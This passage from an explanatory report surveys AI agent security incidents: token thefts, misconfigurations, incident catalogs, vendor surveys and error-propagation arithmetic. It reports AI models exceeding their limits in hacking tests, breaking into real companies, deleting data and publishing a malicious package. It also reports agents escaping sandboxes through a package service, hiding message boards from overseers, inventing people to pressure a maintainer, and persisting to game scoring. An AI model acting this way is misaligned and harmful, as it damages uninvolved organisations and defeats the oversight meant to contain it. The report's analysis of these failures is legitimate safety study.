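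| First known use of stolen tokens to response | 12 days | Several weeks, by Trend Micro's dating |
| Expiry of the stolen tokens | Not published | Not published |

The Drift breach gave the attacker access to hundreds of companies in one hop. The Vercel breach was narrower, but it spread in two hops, from Context.ai to Vercel and then to Vercel customers who had no dealings with Context.ai. Wiz's *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise* calls it "a double supply chain attack" for this reason.

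The missing expiry dates matter less than they seem to, because Drift's stolen credentials included refresh tokens, which probably would have let the attacker renew access until somebody revoked it. Tokens that expire quickly, or that work only for the program they were issued to, would have been much less useful to a thief. But the secrets exposed in these breaches, such as the keys in Cloudflare's tickets and the passwords in Vercel's variables, often have no expiry date. Vercel warned its customers that deleting a project, or even their whole account, wouldn't make a stolen password safe. They had to change the password wherever it worked.

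### What could each company have seen?

Salesloft had the earliest chance to catch the Drift attacker. A guest user and new workflows had appeared in its GitHub account, and Mandiant found requests sent through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

Drift's customers had fewer signs of the attack to look for. Drift's own traffic came from a known set of internet addresses, while the attacker used others, several of them on Tor. Some of the attacker's requests were also labeled "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0", a name that suggests a program for fetching data from many organizations' Salesforce accounts. Salesforce was probably best placed to notice the pattern, since it hosted all those accounts.

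Okta, which sells login software and also used Drift, had set Salesforce to accept Drift's tokens only from Drift's IP addresses. Its chief security officer, David Bradbury, told CyberScoop that Okta saw a "short burst of attempts" from other addresses, all of which failed. But an attacker sending the same requests from Drift's own servers would have passed the check. CyberScoop reports that many companies skip such limits because setting them up is slow manual work that needs input from every vendor.

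In the Vercel case, the easiest missed opportunity was in March, when Context.ai was closing the product and could have cancelled every token it held with almost no harm to its business. Even that might have been too late, because Trend Micro dates the first use of the Vercel employee's token to the same month. Vercel could have found the "Allow All" grant at any time by reviewing which outside applications its employees had connected, or blocked such grants in advance. It later found more victims through its logs, which recorded when somebody read an environment variable.

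Vercel's customers could see almost nothing of this exposure, because they had never approved Context.ai and the grant that exposed them was in another company's Google account. Their earliest warning would have been an alert like Zagoruiko's, or a notice from Vercel if it had a duty to send one. CyberScoop's *Vercel's security breach started with malware disguised as Roblox cheats* reports that Vercel and Context.ai each put some of the blame on the other. Each is partly right, because the attack needed both a token stolen from Context.ai and a Vercel setting that let an employee grant such broad access.

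### Did it matter that these were AI products?

There is a good case that the AI's own behaviour did not cause these breaches. None of the published accounts describes an agent choosing a harmful action, a model making a mistake or anyone using prompt injection. People stole tokens and used them with ordinary scripts. Sources also differ on whether to call Drift an agent. A CyberScoop headline calls it an "AI agent", while the FBI calls it an AI chatbot. The closest link to AI in the attacks themselves is a suspicion by Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, that the attackers were "significantly accelerated by AI". He based this on their speed and their knowledge of Vercel, but scripts written by people who had studied the product could explain both.

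The breach at Gainsight, which sells customer-tracking software, is the best evidence for this view. The company's stored tokens exposed Salesforce accounts, just as Drift's did. Trend Micro also compares the Vercel breach with those disclosed by two services for software developers, Codecov in 2021 and CircleCI in 2023, before agents were common.

The objection is right that a better-behaved model would not have prevented either breach. But agents can make such breaches larger, because they give vendors more that can be stolen.

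AI agents tend to be granted broader access than ordinary software. A scheduling tool needs access to a calendar and little else. An assistant that will do whatever its user asks might need the calendar today and the mailbox tomorrow, so it is easiest to request everything at the start. The "Allow All" grant at Vercel fits this pattern. Drift is a weaker example. Its token could read the text of all Cloudflare's support cases, which seems like a lot for a website chatbot, but an ordinary sales tool could have had the same access.

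Vendors also have to store more tokens for agents, because agents rely on refresh tokens to keep working after the user has left. An agent that works across six applications may need six refresh tokens. Vercel warned that the break-in at Context.ai had potentially affected hundreds of users across many organizations, even though it involved a side product that Context.ai had already decided to close.

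Agents also encourage more connections, because each system they can reach makes them more useful. The Office Suite relied on another company to link its agents to users' applications. An employee could set this up in a few clicks, without a contract or a security review. Vendors add connections too. In 2026, Salesloft told customers that two more outside companies, Ada Chatbot and 1Mind, would process data for its services, including Drift. The notices don't indicate whether either company holds customers' tokens, but Drift's customers now depend on the security of both.

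It is unclear how much this adds to the risk. Nobody has published a comparison of agent vendors and other software companies by how many tokens they hold or how much access those tokens give. The argument rests on how agents work and on a few cases. Among these, only the Context.ai case shows broad access granted to an agent product leading directly to a breach.

AI products have also created a newer target, the keys that companies use to pay for language models. Thieves use them to run models at the owner's expense, a practice known as LLM-jacking. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) reported in November that hackers had been harvesting these keys. A month earlier, *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that a breach at OpenCode, which makes a coding agent,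 may have exposed keys belonging to 1.4% of its users.

LiteLLM makes a gateway, a program through which a company sends requests to many different models and can also give agents access to tools. Gateways therefore tend to collect credentials in one place. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traced an attack that began with a master key someone put in a public code repository in May 2026, where it remained visible for about five months. Attackers later stole three GitHub tokens, and on October 21 LiteLLM's own release system published a compromised version of the software for customers to download.

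## What goes wrong when an agent's surroundings are misconfigured?

The attackers in the Drift and Vercel breaches had to steal tokens before they could read anything, but a misconfiguration can let intruders in without them. An agent depends on other software, including the service that accepts its requests, the databases that store its conversations, its settings files and the network around it. An error in any of these can be inbound, letting outsiders reach the agent or its data, or outbound, letting the agent reach things nobody meant it to touch. The token that Cursor found at PocketOS is an example of an outbound error.

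### BodySnatcher: acting as someone else without logging in

ServiceNow sells software that large companies use to run help desks and handle internal requests. In October 2025, the security firm AppOmni told ServiceNow about a flaw in its AI platform, later known as BodySnatcher. ServiceNow's notice, quoted in TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation*, describes a flaw that could let someone who had not logged in "impersonate another user" and do whatever that user was allowed to do. The platform was missing an authentication check, and AppOmni's researcher, Aaron Costello, found that a user's email address was enough to pass as that user. A stranger with an administrator's address would therefore have had that administrator's powers.

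GCVE, a public database of software flaws, classifies BodySnatcher under "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", a different fault from the missing login. Impersonating someone to a chatbot does little harm if the chatbot can only look up opening hours, but ServiceNow's agents could carry out real work on behalf of the person being impersonated.

ServiceNow rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity and updated most of the systems it hosts on October 30. It also gave the update to partners and to customers who run the software themselves. The GCVE entry lists exploitation as "none", so there was no known attack when the entry was written. The fault was in the product, not in a setting customers had chosen, so even a customer with excellent login rules was exposed.

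### Sears Home Services: 3.7 million records without a password

Sears Home Services, which repairs household appliances, uses a chatbot called Samantha to talk to customers and a platform called KAIros for scheduling. The security researcher Jeremiah Fowler found three of the company's databases open to anyone on the internet. In *Lessons From A Chatbot Incident*, Fowler counts about 3.7 million records in total. SC Media breaks this down into more than 2.1 million text files, nearly 1.4 million recordings of customer calls, and over 200,000 spreadsheets and related audio files.

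The files contained names, home addresses, email addresses and some phone numbers, along with details of customers' appliances and repair appointments. One spreadsheet held 54,359 complete chats, according to ExpressVPN's published account. Some of the recordings last for hours, as the host of The 21st Show noted while interviewing Fowler for *The pitfalls of AI chatbots in customer service*. A fraudster who knew which appliance a customer owned and when the technician was due could make a convincing phone call to that customer.

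The chatbot hadn't malfunctioned, but someone had stored its detailed records of each conversation where anyone could open them without logging in. Fowler notified the parent company, Transformco, and public access ended the next day.

### Asana: the right login, the wrong company's data

In June 2025 Asana, which makes software for planning and tracking work, discovered a bug in its new MCP server that could show one customer's information to another customer's users. Asana took the server offline, fixed the bug and brought the server back on June 17, after warning roughly 1,000 customers that the bug might have affected them.

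The service failed to keep customers' data separate, which a shared service has to do on every request. This could have happened even if everyone involved had logged in correctly with a valid token. The checks that MCP requires wouldn't have caught it, because they establish that a token was issued for the server, not that the returned data belongs to the right company. Customers could do little to protect themselves apart from not connecting, since both the data and the faulty code were on Asana's side.

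### A missing file and a leaked password

In November 2026, a coding assistant leaked passwords during a routine code review. Udinmwen (2026), in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, reports that the assistant couldn't find its configuration file, which holds the settings a program needs, so it read all the environment variables on the computer instead. The Vercel attacker went after the same kind of settings. Over ten sessions, the assistant repeatedly read entire configuration files, and the leaked secrets included passwords for live systems and tokens for personnel software.

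An agent can leak a password just by reading it. Whatever the agent reads becomes part of the model's input, so if the model runs on another company's servers, the password is sent there. It may also end up in a saved transcript. A person looking for one setting might scroll past the passwords and forget them, but an agent's tools usually copy everything they return into the model's input. The missing file prompted the search, but the larger fault was that the assistant could read secrets it didn't need for a code review.

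The story should carry limited weight. TechRadar tags it with AI Scout, a product of the security vendor NordLayer, so it may have come from a company with a commercial interest in it. Much of it also relies on the assistant's own admission, which has the same weakness as the "confession" at PocketOS.

A second case from that month involves a safety feature in Claude Code, which asks the developer before running certain commands. The developer can tell it not to ask again, and it stores these approvals in a settings file on the developer's machine. If an approved command has a password in it, the password can end up in the file, which developers sometimes publish along with their code. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that the security firm Apiiro found 1,122 secrets in such files in public repositories. It found another 1,160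 in older versions of the code, shared settings files and saved chats with agents. Someone could find such secrets by searching public code, without attacking the agent.

### Hacking tests that were connected to the internet

AI companies test how well their models can hack before releasing them, partly to decide which safeguards the models will need. A common exercise is capture the flag, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Testers usually switch off the filters that would block hacking so they can measure what the model can do. The exercise is therefore safe only if the model can't reach real systems.

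Irregular, a security firm, builds and runs such exercises for several AI companies. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all entered real organizations' systems from Irregular's test environments, which were connected to the internet by mistake.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three cases on July 30. Anthropic had told its models they were in a simulation with no internet access. This was false, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew it, and Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies. The instructions also didn't limit where a model could look for the flag.

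Other faults in the exercises made matters worse. In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. In another, the practice machine shut down automatically after 24 hours while the model was still working on it, and the model looked for a replacement.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the company with the matching name in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In September Anthropic added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it recognized that the company was real.

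Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which developers install most Python software. PyPI removed it within about an hour, but 15 systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that scan new packages for malware. One scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database. The company had no connection to the exercise or its fictional target, and was affected because it installs whatever appears on PyPI.

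Anthropic disclosed a fourth case on September 9, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into other parties' systems in January, after finding no way to abandon its task. Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. A wider search of roughly 481 million found nothing else as serious. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by July 30 hadn't noticed the intrusions on their own.

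The other companies' cases look very similar. OpenAI (2026) reported that a fictional target again shared its name with a real domain, and that its model broke into the real website. Irregular found no effects beyond that site's own data. Meta also blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) cites a report by The Information that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, altered the internal environment of the company it entered. Blunt Rochester (2026), a US senator, wrote to Meta's chief executive questioning the company's containment and monitoring, and how it authorizes tests with reduced safeguards.

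Google took the longest to disclose its incidents. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that Gemini entered three companies' systems in May during an exercise in which a fictional company shared a real company's name. Irregular says it notified the affected laboratories in late July, but Google confirmed the incidents only on September 18, after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported them. The damage appears smaller than in the other cases. Gemini stopped once it identified the companies as real, and Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, says it reportedly took no information.

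A source told Axios, which published Sabin's article, that Irregular and the labs hadn't fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards. That fits Anthropic's account of a misunderstanding. It also makes this a supplier failure much like Drift, in which one firm's fault reached several large customers and, through them, companies that had never heard of the firm.

### Hugging Face: the models got around the isolation

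In OpenAI's best-known case, by contrast, the company had meant to block internet access, but its models got around the block. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes internal hacking tests in July. The models worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages. They reached the internet through that service, which had its own connection.

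OpenAI had warnings. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages in the package service and, in some cases, reaching the internet. On July 4 heavy agent activity knocked the service offline. Security staff rebuilt it, which also wiped the messages. The tests then resumed. The leaders handling that incident didn't know about the improvised message board or see why it mattered. By July 8 the agents had built another message board.

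The agents then spent several days inside the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and gained credentials for its messaging platform. They also took control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 19, and OpenAI acknowledged its part two days later. OpenAI reports that its customers' data and its products were not affected.

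The test encouraged this persistence. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. Many agents already had the flag they needed but kept attacking Hugging Face because they had read that the scoring also checked how a model found the flag. OpenAI's version of the scoring didn't check this, so the intrusion didn't improve the results.

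### The UK test with internet access by design

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI's incident report, published in August 2026, covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. Across 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

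In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, though it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance. On July 28, three days after the behavior began, its security staff noticed unusual traffic and stopped everything within about an hour.

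This setup also had mistakes. AISI had told the agents which networks to attack, but not what they were allowed to do on the internet. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. But some agents behaved the same way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol used a GitHub token that another laboratory's agent had left publicly visible. Neither company had arranged for the agents to share anything.

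### Was it the isolation or the models?

The table separates the cases by how the models came to have internet access.

| Test | Models from | Internet access | First disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular's exercises | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google | On by mistake | July 30 to September 18 |
| OpenAI's internal tests (Hugging Face) | OpenAI | Blocked, but the models got around it | July 21 |
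| AISI's exercise | Anthropic and OpenAI, among others | On by design | August 4 |

In July, Anthropic judged that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than a model failure. There are good reasons for this view. Anthropic believes that none of its four cases would have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended. Models from four companies had the same problem in one supplier's exercises, which suggests a common cause outside the models. Practice networks are also built to look real, so a model that has been told there is no internet has some reason to assume a real website is part of the exercise.

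By September, however, Anthropic had concluded that the models were also at fault. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they wrote. Its researchers showed each piece of output from the PyPI incident on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labeled incoming evidence as real only three times, in about 1% of its actions, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning.

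The gap between 79% and 1% probably overstates the bias. The copies saw each output without the preceding conversation, in which Anthropic had falsely said there was no internet access. Some of the gap therefore comes from that false statement rather than from a wish to carry on.

Another experiment largely avoids this problem. Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package, and changed only the evidence it saw. When the signs of a real system were stronger, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. But it still acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays, much as before. It stopped uploading the package by its original route only when it was told explicitly that the machine was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of replays. If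 an honest mistake fully explained the model's behavior, stronger evidence should have changed what it did as well as what it wrote.

The research model's good behavior also looks less reassuring now than it did in July, when Anthropic took some comfort from the fact that this model, the newest of the three, had stopped on its own. When the researchers replayed the run from the point where the model recognized a real company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

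Some of the replays support the first explanation, because small changes to the setup made a large difference. When Anthropic gave the research model a permitted way to give up, it always did so within four turns of losing its practice machine. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. A reminder to stay within the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. An instruction at the start of a run lasting ten hours or more might be even less effective, although Anthropic didn't test that.

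The AISI exercise is useful here because AISI left the internet connection open deliberately. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, in 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in 35 runs, and the other five models took none in the remaining 44. All the models had internet access, so access alone can't explain the difference, though weaker models may have lacked the skill to try. In August AISI could not yet say when its agents had understood that they were acting in the real world, so they may have taken some of these actions in the mistaken belief that they weren't.

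The models in Irregular's exercises reached real companies because their isolation was faulty, but much of what they did next came from faulty behavior. For a hacking test, sealing the network is more dependable than correcting the model's behavior, though the Hugging Face case suggests that a capable model may still find a way out. Most businesses can't seal off their agents, because the agents need other companies' systems to do their jobs. The invoice agent, for example, has to reach the bank and the accounting provider.

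The models in these tests had been told to attack something, and their usual filters were off, so the results don't mean an invoice agent is likely to break into a bank. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use. It found that the filters on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, and that the classifier that reviews Claude Code's actions in automatic mode would have blocked two of them. Newer models also did better in a simulated version of the exercise. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. That rate is still high, and Anthropic is unsure how well the simulation predicts real behavior.

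Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation, confirm that each task has a solution and watch the runs as they happen. It also asks them to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If somebody leaves a connection open, the second wording becomes false and gives the model a reason to treat real systems as fake, while the first still applies.

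## How common are these failures?

PocketOS, the Drift breach and the escaped hacking tests became well known because so much went wrong, so they are a poor guide to how often agents fail. Researchers have tried to measure how common failures are by counting published incidents, and security companies have paid for surveys of other firms' experiences.

### Cyera's count

In May 2026, the data security company Cyera published one of the largest counts of these failures, *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026). It draws on 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, collected from incident databases, AI safety research, the security press and online threads about failures in live systems. Halamish and Tokarev used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the records, pick out cases where an AI system had damaged an organization, and group those cases. The research team then reviewed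 the results by hand.

This left 344 cases. The study's summary describes 188 of them as direct harm by an autonomous system with no outside attacker, but a later passage describes the same 188 as cases that "directly involved corporate production environments". The two descriptions are not equivalent, because an attacker can hit a production system and an agent can wipe a developer's laptop with no attacker involved.

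The published categories are:

| Category | Cases |
|---|---|
| Poor access control, bypassed safeguards or extra privileges | 59 |
| Exposed data or secrets | 22 |
| Real-world damage | 137 |

The real-world damage consists of 65 deletions, 30 disruptions to services or vehicles, 23 silent errors such as invented records, and 19 financial losses. These do add up to 137, but the three main categories add up to 218, which matches neither 344 nor 188. Another passage gives 18 cases of exposure instead of 22, but using that figure doesn't resolve the mismatch. Leaving out the 30 disruptions gives exactly 188, but this may be a coincidence, and it would exclude the AWS outage, which the study uses as an example of damage to a live system.

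Some of the individual cases are doubtful too. Three incidents that the study lists as separate each involved a $47,000 bill from an agent stuck in a loop, so they could be one story retold. The study also counts the open Sears databases, although the chatbot had not malfunctioned. It reports permanent data loss at PocketOS, but the company got its data back.

The study is still decent evidence that agents repeatedly do damage without an attacker, and that deletion is the form people report most. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) found the same in a more careful count, *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. They checked 253 reported incidents against the most detailed source they could find for each. They corrected 76 of them, and sources contradicted another two. Of the 199 that met their criteria, 72 had caused harm in ordinary use. No attacker was involved in 62 of those 72, and data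 loss was the most common harm, with 32 cases.

Another 89 of the 199 were attacks that researchers had demonstrated on real products, and all but one of these involved an adversary. Including these demonstrations makes attackers look like the main problem, although they were involved in only a small share of the cases that caused actual harm.

### Why the totals differ so much

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) found 695 agent incidents in two public databases. *The CASE Framework* (2026) used one of those databases, along with company reports and other sources, and counted 62. It required evidence that the system had planned and used tools, and enough technical detail to establish what went wrong. Stricter criteria can therefore reduce the total about tenfold.

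Catalogs also differ in what they count as one incident. In the Agent Incident Registry, Kumar and colleagues record each attack campaign once, however many victims it had, so a theft from hundreds of companies can count the same as one emptied mailbox. One entry in the OECD's monitor, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), covers a study of nearly 700 cases. Cyera used OECD trackers as a source.

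All these catalogs include only failures that somebody has published. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that they mostly capture dramatic public cases and that nobody collects the subtler failures companies find internally. Halamish and Tokarev expect heavy under-reporting, especially of exposed secrets and excess permissions, which a company can fix quietly or never notice. A single busy publisher can also noticeably inflate the registry's totals. One security research website supplied 75 of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted.

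### Did failures really jump in December 2025?

Cyera found only 27 cases from January to November 2025, then a sharp increase from December. Halamish and Tokarev attribute the increase to companies adopting coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor. More failures per agent, more agents or more reporting could each explain it.

Wang and colleagues also found a large increase in incidents with no attacker, from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, or from about one a month to nearly eight. Incidents with an attacker rose much less, from 50 to 59. Some of the growth may come from increased disclosure, because 28 of the 199 incidents happened in AI companies' evaluations, and outsiders usually hear about those incidents only if somebody chooses to publish them.

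*The CASE Framework* has 37 cases from 2025 and 11 from the first seven months of 2026, about half as many per month, although it calls its record "accelerating". The most likely reason for the drop is that technical details take time to appear, so recent incidents are missing. This delay makes it hard to identify a trend in such a small collection.

The best attempt to separate a rise in failures from a rise in publicity is *Scheming in the wild*, from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for screenshots and shared chats in which AI systems disobeyed or deceived people. They found 65 incidents in the first month of their study, which began in October 2025, and 319 in the last, which ended in March 2026, a 4.9-fold increase. Over the same period, posts discussing such behavior rose only 1.7-fold, and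 negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold.

More complaining about AI therefore can't easily explain the whole increase. But Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that the increase could reflect worse behavior, more use of agents, or people posting better evidence. Of their 698 incidents, 516 received the lowest qualifying score.

There is little evidence that agents have become more likely to fail at a given task. Wang and colleagues rebuilt 96 of the incidents offline and ran five current models on them. The models repeated the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs, but in at most 1% when the researchers removed the hazard identified as the cause in the incident report. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused harm in 12% of runs on the 63 replications where it could be tested, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five on the same set. This is only one newer model, and its safety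 filter blocked many of the remaining tests.

The rise most plausibly comes mainly from more agents doing more work, and partly from more reporting. The extra work would still mean more damage for the companies affected, even if each agent had become safer.

### What companies say about themselves

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, ran two of the most quoted surveys. Both were online, and each had a sponsor that paid for it and helped write the questions.

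Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports that 53% of respondents said agents had exceeded their intended permissions, and 47% had experienced a security incident involving an agent in the past year. The survey collected 445 responses from IT and security professionals in September and November 2025. Zenity, which sells security software for agents, sponsored it. Zenity's chief executive, Ben Kliger, described permission violations as "routine for 9 in 10 organizations". He seems to have counted everyone except the 8% who said their agents never exceed their permissions. But about 39% reported neither that violations had happened nor that they never do, and many of them may not have known.

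The second survey collected 418 responses in January 2026 and was sponsored by Token Security, which sells tools for finding and managing agents. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026), 65% of respondents reported at least one agent-related incident in the past year. The two surveys had different respondents and questions, so the increase from 47% isn't evidence of a trend.

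In the same survey, 68% of respondents were highly confident that they could see their agents, yet 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, so at least half gave both answers. Both can be true, since a company with good monitoring will find more unknown agents than one that never looks. The headline also overstates the result, because an agent that a company has discovered is no longer unknown.

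No respondent reported "zero material business impact", which is surprising because security incidents usually include near misses. Either respondents left out the near misses, or they were less likely to choose that answer because of how the question was asked.

A third survey, from October 2026, covered 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports that 70% now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. This suggests that agents are doing more on their own, though not that 70% let them do everything unsupervised. While 84% said they could see how AI accessed their data and systems, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent took. Zorz doesn't name a sponsor alongside these results, but quotes an executive from the security vendor Illumio about them.

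Other surveys give an even wider range. *Half of Firms Report AI Agent Security Incidents* (DIGIT, 2026) covers research by Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) covers a survey by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), which the security vendor Cequence sponsored. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a survey by the security vendor Trellix. The news agency AAP reported the results of a study by Economist Enterprise with support from Rubrik, which sells data backup and recovery.

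| Reported in | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance, with Zenity | 445 IT and security professionals | A security incident involving an agent in the past year | 47% |
| DIGIT | Companies | An agent security incident | About half |
| Cloud Security Alliance, with Token Security | 418 IT and security professionals | An agent-related incident in the past year | 65% |
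| Mascellino | Enterprises | Agents acting beyond their intended scope | 65% |
| Zorz | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers | An AI-related security issue "or warning sign" in the past year | About 75% |
| Pogorelec | 600 chief information security officers | "AI agent insider risk" | 95% |
| AAP | More than 800 business decision-makers, all with agents in live use | A "disruptive" agent-related incident | 98% |

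Some of the difference between these figures comes from wording, since a company is much more likely to have seen a warning sign than a security incident. The 98% figure also covers only companies that already run agents. Even among those, it seems unlikely that almost all have suffered a serious disruption, so "disruptive" probably included some minor problems.

### Why none of these is a failure rate

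A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of chances to fail. For agents, that second number could count agents running, tasks attempted or actions taken. None of the catalogs or surveys provides it.

The share of companies with an incident is a poor substitute for the incident rate per agent. Suppose each agent has a 10% chance of causing an incident in a year, independently of the others. A company with ten agents has about a 65% chance of at least one incident. If the chance is only 1% per agent, a company with 105 agents has about the same 65% chance. Token Security's result fits both cases, although each agent in the first is ten times as likely to cause an incident. A company's chance of an incident also approaches 100% as it adds agents, even if none of them gets any worse.

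The replication experiment comes closer to a true rate, but it measures how often a model causes harm once it has already met a hazard. Nobody knows how often agents meet such hazards in actual use. The companies that run the models could find out more, since few outsiders could search transcripts on the scale that Anthropic did after its hacking tests.

The surveys also have biases in both directions, and their net effect is unknown. People who have had trouble with agents may be more willing to answer a survey about them, which would push the numbers up. The sponsors also sell products to address these failures, so they benefit from alarming results. But companies can't report incidents they never noticed, which pushes the numbers down. In the Zenity survey, 44% of respondents had low or no confidence that they could detect threats specific to agents. Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous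 but Not Controlled* (2026), the full report on the Token Security survey, found that 59% mostly monitored their agents periodically rather than continuously.

Comparisons within one survey avoid some of these problems but have others. In SC Media's *The real crisis*, Ev Kontsevoy describes a survey of 205 infrastructure security leaders by Teleport, where he is chief executive and which sells access controls. Organizations that gave AI systems too many privileges reported a 76% incident rate, compared with 17% for those that applied least privilege. Kontsevoy attributes this 4.5-fold difference to restricting access.

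The direction of the difference is plausible, but its size is doubtful. The survey found that 70% of organizations gave AI more privileges than a person in the same job. That left at most about 60 for comparison, and 17% of 60 is roughly ten organizations. Companies that use AI heavily may also be the ones that grant it broad access, and they would have more incidents regardless of access. The survey also found a 72% incident rate at companies that felt confident about their AI, compared with 33% at less confident ones. Confidence may make people careless, but it could also just be more common at companies that use AI heavily.

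### How many failures crossed from one company to another?

No catalog or survey reports how common these failures are. The nearest figures are for failures involving several agents, which may all belong to the same company. Wang and colleagues place 8 of their 199 incidents in multi-agent settings. *The CASE Framework* attributes 7 of its 62 cases mainly to interactions between agents and another 10 partly to them. Its rules assign each case to the first control that could have stopped it, which tends to favor single-agent explanations. It also describes in detail a chain reaction through a company's IT agents, but states that this is a scenario assembled from separate failures, not a documented incident.

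Catalogs of agent behavior can also miss the breaches that reached the most companies. Wang and colleagues include an event only if an agent's own action caused harm or served an attacker, which excludes the token thefts at Drift and Context.ai.

At least six documented events in 2025 and 2026 crossed company lines: the PocketOS deletion, the token thefts at Drift, Gainsight and Context.ai, the misconfigured tests at Irregular, and the intrusion at Hugging Face. Attackers caused the three thefts, but the other three events happened without an attacker. The count would be seven if it included Asana's bug, which affected customers of a single service. Counting victims instead of events would give a much larger number, since the Drift theft alone reached many companies.

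The real total is higher than six, because a company that loses data through a supplier's agent may never learn that an agent was involved. Dividing six by Cyera's 344 cases wouldn't give a meaningful share, because Cyera was counting something else.

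## How do errors spread from one agent to the next?

Public accounts of incidents seldom include the messages that agents sent each other, so we can't tell from them why one mistake stops at the next agent and another reaches the whole company. Researchers have instead built small teams of agents, planted or tracked errors in them, and counted how many agents repeated those errors. Two simple models with hypothetical numbers make the results easier to understand.

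### Two simple models

If a job has n steps and each goes wrong independently with probability p, the chance that every step succeeds is (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose the invoice agent gets each step wrong 2% of the time and a batch of invoices takes 20 steps. The chance that a batch has no mistakes is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so about 33% of batches contain at least one mistake.

To see how far errors spread, suppose each faulty output reaches k other agents, and each of those, with probability q, accepts it and produces a faulty output of its own. One error then leads to an average of kq new ones in the next round, (kq)² in the round after, and so on. Errors multiply if kq is above 1 and die out if it is below 1, as infections do in an epidemic.

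With k = 3 and q = 0.5, the multiplier kq is 1.5, and a single error leads to an average of about 7.6 new ones in the fifth round. A check that catches 60% of faulty outputs before another agent uses them lowers the multiplier to 0.6 and the fifth-round average to less than 0.1. Catching anything over a third of faulty outputs brings the multiplier below 1, so each round has fewer new errors on average than the one before.

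These calculations assume that errors and checks are independent. But agents that run on the same language model tend to make the same mistakes, and a checker that runs on it tends to miss them. Suppose a quarter of all errors come from a blind spot that the checker shares, so it catches none of those, and it catches 80% of the rest. It still catches 60% overall, but the outcome is very different:

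| Round | New errors, no check | Check catches 60% of every kind | Check catches 60% overall, with a blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
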